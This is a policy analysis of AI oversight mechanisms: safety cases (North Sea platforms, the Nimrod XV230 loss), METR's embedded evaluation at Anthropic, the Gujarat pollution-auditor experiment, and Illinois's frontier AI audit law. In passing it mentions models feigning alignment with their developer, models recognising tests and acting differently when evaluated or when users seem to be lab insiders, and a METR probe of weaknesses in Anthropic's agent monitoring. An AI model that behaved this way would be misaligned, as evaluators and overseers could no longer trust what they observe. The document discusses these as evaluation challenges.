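The last figure is only roughly comparable, because the reporting rules had changed and 13 releases still had no classification. Serious releases became less common, but not steadily. In 2018 HSE was still warning operators that some releases had come close to causing a disaster (JPT, *Offshore Industry Has Come Perilously Close to Disaster*).

A raw count of releases can fall because there are fewer platforms or because the remaining ones are newer. Acheampong and colleagues therefore modelled the number of releases per installation from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. They found that releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over 16 years. They see this as evidence that companies and the regulator were reducing major hazards as the safety-case regime intended.

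Their other results make that conclusion less secure. When they added the oil price to the same model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so the model may not be able to separate the effects of time and price. When they also added production, the estimate became a small rise, again indistinguishable from zero.

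The timing also makes it harder to credit the regulations. In a version of the model that estimates each year separately, the rate of releases stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell to roughly 40% below that level in 2008–2010. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the continuing fall in major releases and suggests a problem with the data or the model. Leaving 2011 aside, the fall came more than a decade after the regulations. It fits better with a later campaign in which, according to FABIG, HSE set targets for cutting serious releases by 10% a year from their 2001/02 level. But major releases had started to fall by the late 1990s, so the earlier reforms may have helped to prevent the worst leaks.

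Even perfect accident figures could not isolate the effect of safety cases. A new regulator took over at about the same time, and the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines from 1989. Hansard (1996) records four new sets of offshore safety regulations since Cullen's report. Companies also made their own changes after the disaster, some because they knew that safety cases were coming. The regulations covered every installation in British waters, so there was no similar group without them for comparison.

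HSE tried to separate these influences by asking managers. In a survey by Aberdeen University, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Complying with the regulations had cost the industry £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The companies surveyed could quantify less than £20 million of financial benefits, though they all said there were other benefits they couldn't quantify.

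### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which reported in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

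The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems prepared the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team prepared the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

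The review found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning not fully dealt with, and 30% without a risk classification. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. BAE nevertheless gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the task was complete. The project team signed off the work, and QinetiQ supported this without reading the reports. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the hot pipe as tolerable.

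The review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames these failures on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and have little reason to inspect the pipe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one.

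The Nimrod's 30-year record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. An aircraft at risk of a rare kind of fire can fly for decades without one, much as a developer could release ten risky models without a catastrophe. Flights made before the air force added mid-air refuelling were also no evidence that the new equipment was safe.

Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He still saw value in safety cases but wanted a change of emphasis. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites his advice to use them to manage risk rather than assume safety.

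### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the fault lies in the method itself and not just in one badly prepared case. Her main objection, developed in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) and other work, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would have analysts look instead for ways it could be unsafe. She also argues that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

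Others share the first concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Calculating how much confidence the argument deserves may not help, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of doing so gives trustworthy results in practice.

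Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write a safety case at the end of development. They respond to doubts about effectiveness by saying that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost either. This is a fair answer to anyone who singles out safety cases, but it gives a government no reason to require them.

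Leveson has also suggested that reviewers come to share the outlook of the people whose evidence they read. In *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another discussion on the list had seen no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aviation, and knew of companies that submitted the same evidence to both. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements, and they concern reviewers, so they do little to answer Leveson's point about the people who write safety cases.

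### When a safety case changes what a company does

Differences between the offshore regulator and the Nimrod's reviewers help to explain their results. HSE's assessors knew enough to find basic errors in a company's risk calculations, and about 40% of the Issue Notes in its sample challenged the analysis of hazards and risks. QinetiQ also had technical expertise, but could not apply it because it had not read the reports.

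HSE could also stop an installation from operating even if the owner disagreed. The ministry owned the Nimrod, commissioned its safety case and decided whether to accept it, so a refusal would have disrupted the ministry's own operations. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs have a similar weakness, because everyone with a veto works for the company.

The reviewer's instructions also matter. HSE's assessors looked for reasons to withhold acceptance, and companies had to prepare for that. One manager told the Aberdeen researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". In contrast, the people working on the Nimrod were completing a file about an aircraft they already trusted. OpenAI's dissent report would add a search for faults like HSE's to the company's own review.

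This kind of review takes time. By March 1995, almost two years after the regulations came into force, HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases for existing installations, even though the work was one of its highest priorities. Oil platforms operate for decades, so their owners could wait. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a regulator working at HSE's pace would still be reviewing the safety case for one model when its successor was ready.

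## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

An assessor who waits for a developer's finished file will often be too late, as HSE was with some of the early platform designs. Anthropic is experimenting with letting outside assessors, usually called *embedded evaluators*, work in its offices while it is still building its models. On 15 October 2026 the company announced that six employees of METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, now had company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Amodei had promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, partly so that somebody outside the company could confirm that a slowdown was real.

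### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

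METR has the most access of any evaluator. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
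| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts free use of the models. SecureBio does not yet have the freedom to publish that Anthropic considers necessary. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after the current review, which covers the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

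Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. The categories themselves are less clear. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists three, but Infobae and CNA describe the same three as off limits to METR altogether. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei had reserved the right in September to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but never a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Proprietary" could cover much of what an evaluator would want to cite.

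The terms resulted from some bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access.

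### How this differs from a test before release

Most outside scrutiny of frontier models has consisted of short tests before release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and government bodies such as the AI Security Institute do similar work. These tests can measure what a model is able to do. But the developer may already have been using the model internally for weeks, and the tests don't show how closely anyone monitored it during that time or how good the next model will be. Sometimes evaluators have not had the final version of the model. When METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 for OpenAI, it said it would need to test the final version, and do some training of its own, before it could judge the risks reliably.

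A more thorough approach is to assess the company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR tried this with several developers in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each developer provided its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write out as they work, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. METR (2026) told its donors in June that this approach looked much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessments tied to a single release.

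Pre-release tests are still useful because they examine the model that customers will get, and because an evaluator can give the same tasks to models from different companies and compare the scores. METR still runs them alongside its work inside companies.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed result of METR's access is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI doing part of the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anybody has prepared for them. Anthropic sets its own threshold for AI research at two years of progress in one year. In August it had said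 that its models had not reached that threshold and, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it invited METR to examine the claim.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. The staff saw figures on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models.

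Their main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, then at 1.9 times that rate it would rise by 19 points a year, almost two years' progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
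|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, in its document on the Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why METR's figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

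METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's computing power. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the company is now progressing at twice the old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little thought into them and because speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

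The conclusion could be wrong in either direction, and METR's team still disagrees about parts of it. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. METR found no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible obstacles as it learned more and is not confident in this finding.

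### Which redaction rules applied

METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information from the November report, a much wider right than the one Anthropic described in October. The two sets of terms are easy to confuse because METR's researchers were still at work when Anthropic announced the new ones. On the day of publication, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that the assessment had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The older, wider terms therefore applied, and the November redactions are not evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the new ones.

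METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets in particular that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. Relations had been easier a year earlier, when METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage to be justified on balance.

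McCandlish accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the material is commercially sensitive and that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason is plausible, but withholding the explanation also protects Anthropic's lead, so a reader cannot tell which reason explains a particular deletion. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing anything secret, though secrets might leak from each additional organisation. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

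The October terms might not have made much more public. If the categories fixed in advance include training methods or computing, Anthropic could have removed much of the same evidence. The practical difference is that METR could have said openly that it thought a redaction was unjustified.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find problems before the public suffers. There is some good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of American supervisors' working hours to compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each one, even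 after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank that is among the largest in its district may therefore get more attention than a very similar bank elsewhere.

The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which is some evidence that oversight need not hold a company back. The study was not a true experiment, however, so a bank prominent in its region may differ from its match in ways the researchers could not measure.

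The bank study is also weaker support for Anthropic's arrangement than the comparison suggests. Every bank in the study already had a supervisor with legal powers, and some received more attention than others. A bank has to let its examiners in, and the authority they work for can order it to change what it is doing, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation and can publish a report. Nobody has shown that examiners with no authority behind them would have the same effect on a bank.

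The scale also differs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate, and he thinks six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was delighted that a company had volunteered for this much scrutiny.

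### What six people without a veto can do

Krell's point about numbers is strong. The November assessment took roughly six person-months and covered one subject. Six people could do two such studies at a time, but Anthropic also has to manage risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of its weights and models that act against instructions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team. He also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, and the October arrangement does fairly well at giving them access to people.

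Chiodo worries, however, that evaluators who share an office and go out for drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". METR's record so far is reassuring but limited. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But METR wrote that review before its staff had desks at the company, and capture would probably take longer than a few months to show.

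The models may also behave differently for insiders. Krywko describes a study in which the non-profit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator working on Anthropic's equipment could appear to be such a user.

METR cannot stop a training run or a release, and no statute requires Anthropic to keep giving it inside access. Its influence depends on what it can find out and tell others. In 2026 it learned two things that would have been almost impossible to learn from outside the company.

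Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, and they were better than anything the public had seen. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have argued that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared.

The other is a difference between the public and private versions of the August Risk Report, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97.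 The missing detail mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at two. The public sentence was defensible, but METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

An embedded evaluator could also confirm a delay like Anthropic's in November by checking the original schedule.

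### Whether anything changed

The best-documented effects of outside evaluation at Anthropic are small fixes. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses the employee found.

It is harder to show that METR changed a decision about training or releasing a model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for AI research. The report may have hastened the company's own announcement to investors five days later. But McCandlish had said on 5 November that a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy would follow within weeks, so the company was already working on the question.

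Anthropic told investors in October about the delay to the next training run, before METR published its findings, so the published findings cannot have caused the delay. METR's researchers were still in the building then and may have influenced the decision in conversation, though neither METR nor Anthropic has said so.

OpenAI has only partly kept its matching promise. Apollo Research's team there is as large as METR's at Anthropic, but it cannot freely use what employees say, and thezvi thinks it has less access than Altman promised.

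## The Gujarat experiment: who pays the auditor

Anthropic chose METR as an outside auditor, and OpenAI chose Apollo Research. In most other industries, the company under audit both chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured the effect on both the auditors' reports and the factories' pollution.

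### Audits that the plants bought

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because official inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The auditor sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

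The safeguards were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a plant could look for a lenient auditor. The plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

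### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the board in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They divided 633 candidate plants into two groups at random, then applied the same criteria to both groups to remove plants that did not need an audit. This left 233 plants under a new system and 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
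- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

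To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They then averaged these differences for water and for air:

score = (water average + air average) / 2

A score of zero means the auditor's figures matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution.

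Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. They did not use the repeat readings from old-system plants to pay or discipline anyone. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups.

### What the auditors and the plants did

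Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the repeat readings put 19% in that range. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as only just meeting the limit, perhaps because making up a figure was cheaper than measuring one.

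The table gives the main results for all pollutants studied. Each range is a 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and SD is standard deviation.

| Outcome | Old system | Change under the reform | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | −31 to −16 |
| Auditor's reading minus repeat reading | −0.30 SD | +0.21 SD | 0.07 to 0.35 |
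| Actual pollution, air and water | 0.08 SD | −0.21 SD | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Actual water pollution | 0.11 SD | −0.30 SD | −0.61 to 0.01 |
| Actual air pollution | 0.02 SD | −0.05 SD | −0.16 to 0.06 |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −3 to 8 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it was working at plants under the reform. The reform therefore did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

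The effect on pollution is less certain, because part of the difference comes from a few plants under the old system that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. They think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had poor records and their other samples were also very dirty.

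The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up fewer than 10% of the board's responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit. The threat was credible because the board had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

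The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every reformed plant had random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat readings from the start, and pay for accuracy from the second year. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole package, but not how much each part contributed. Measuring that would have required separate groups of plants for different combinations of the four parts. Testing all 16 combinations would have left about 30 plants in each group, too few for a useful estimate.

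The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some readings were repeated. An auditor paid a higher fee might keep the extra money unless somebody checked the work. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the samples. Copying only the cheapest part might therefore achieve very little.

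Pay for accuracy started later than the other changes, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) relative to the other group, after adjusting for trends. The most likely reason is that auditors became more truthful once their pay depended on accuracy. But all the reformed plants made the change at the same time, so something else that happened to them then could also explain the jump.

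### Why more inspections did little

The same four researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat over much the same period, this time on the regulator's own inspections. It covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. The 481 plants in the treatment group were guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. They averaged about three inspections a year, more than twice as many as the other 479 plants.

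Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. They suggest that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Inspectors had to make these visits at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than when the regulator chose where to go. When it had the choice, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face a severe penalty after a visit, so it had little reason to change.

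The researchers also used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, since no group of plants received extra targeted visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring could make its targeting more effective.

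Random checks worked better in the audit experiment because the colleges were checking the auditors, who had a reason to make every reading accurate when they could not predict which ones would be repeated. In the inspection experiment, random selection replaced selection based on what the regulator already knew about the plants.

### Checking the auditors of American companies

The United States oversees financial auditors but lets companies choose and pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the stock-market regulator also recommended requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress left this out of the act.

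The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when the PCAOB first inspected that auditor. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences to estimate the oversight's effect. It found that once the oversight had begun, investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news and traded more in response to its annual reports. A surprise in profits should move a company's share price more if investors believe its accounts, so this is good evidence that the oversight made financial reports more credible. It is only indirect evidence that the audits improved, because investors might have trusted the new system more than it deserved.

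Evidence that inspections affected the audited companies is weaker. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* studies listed companies that sold new shares. Companies usually sell these shares below the market price, and the discount was larger when PCAOB inspectors had found the company's auditor deficient. This held for clients of the smaller auditors, which the PCAOB inspects every three years. A larger discount gives a company a reason to hire a better auditor, but companies with deficient auditors may also have been riskier in other ways. Neither result shows that managers ran their companies more carefully, which would be the closest equivalent to a plant reducing its pollution.

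### What carries over to frontier AI

A pollution reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it with the same equipment. Some facts about AI models can be rechecked in a similar way. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, another team can run the same cybersecurity tasks and compare the scores. The second team can also check whether a promised safeguard is switched on, or whether a former employee can still access the weights.

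However, no instrument can measure whether the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Two competent auditors may honestly disagree, and a regulator would not know which to penalise. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm. If they earned more for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to leave out unusual concerns that the other team was unlikely to share.

The repeat visits in Gujarat also had the advantage of surprise, which AI auditors lack. Plants knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on the day, but they did not know when the colleges would come. A surprise visit to an AI developer might catch staff neglecting a security rule, but it would not stop a model from recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

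The small number of AI developers and qualified auditors causes further difficulties. The experiment had 42 audit firms at work in its first year. In AI, only twelve developers had safety frameworks in 2025, and few organisations are qualified to assess them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may select auditors from a narrow group. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work.

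A regulator would also have to check a larger share of audits. Suppose it checks one audit in five at random, and every check of a false report exposes it. An auditor who files false reports on ten clients then has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8^10), but one who does so on two clients has only a 36% chance. There are so few AI developers that a regulator could check some of the work in every audit. It could also inspect every developer, so its main decision would be which training runs and safeguards to examine.

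### Which parts could be copied

Independent selection and payment are the easiest parts of the Gujarat experiment to copy, because neither requires a way to measure catastrophic risk. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It also proposes an oversight board that could require rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A levy on developers could finance the fund, and each auditor's fee could be fixed before the work begins. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic decided to invite it, so the selection was not independent.

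Assigning auditors at random each year, as in Gujarat, would suit AI poorly, since an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. A regulator could appoint an AI developer's auditor for several years and forbid the developer to dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure warns readers that an auditor may be biased, but the auditor still has the same reason to please the client. Gujarat's old system certified auditors and limited how long they could serve, and auditors still filed false reports.

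India has since provided for the random assignment of auditors nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025 (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*). But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

Assigning an auditor to an AI developer would also require a law requiring the developer to open its systems to that auditor. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that they had to submit one.

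## Mandatory audits: the Illinois law and its American counterparts

Illinois was the first American state to pass a law requiring AI developers to open their records to an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and developers must hire an auditor starting in 2028. California and New York had already passed laws with most of the same duties, but neither requires an audit. Before signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

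### Who must comply, and from when

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

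The act mainly concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

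The act sets a later start date for only two duties, the framework and the audit, so the others begin when it takes effect, on 1 January 2027. Law firms have summarised the start dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration with the state and whistleblower protection as the duties that begin in 2027, while a table in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists only registration.

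| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Register with the state each year and pay a fee | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
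| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor each year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

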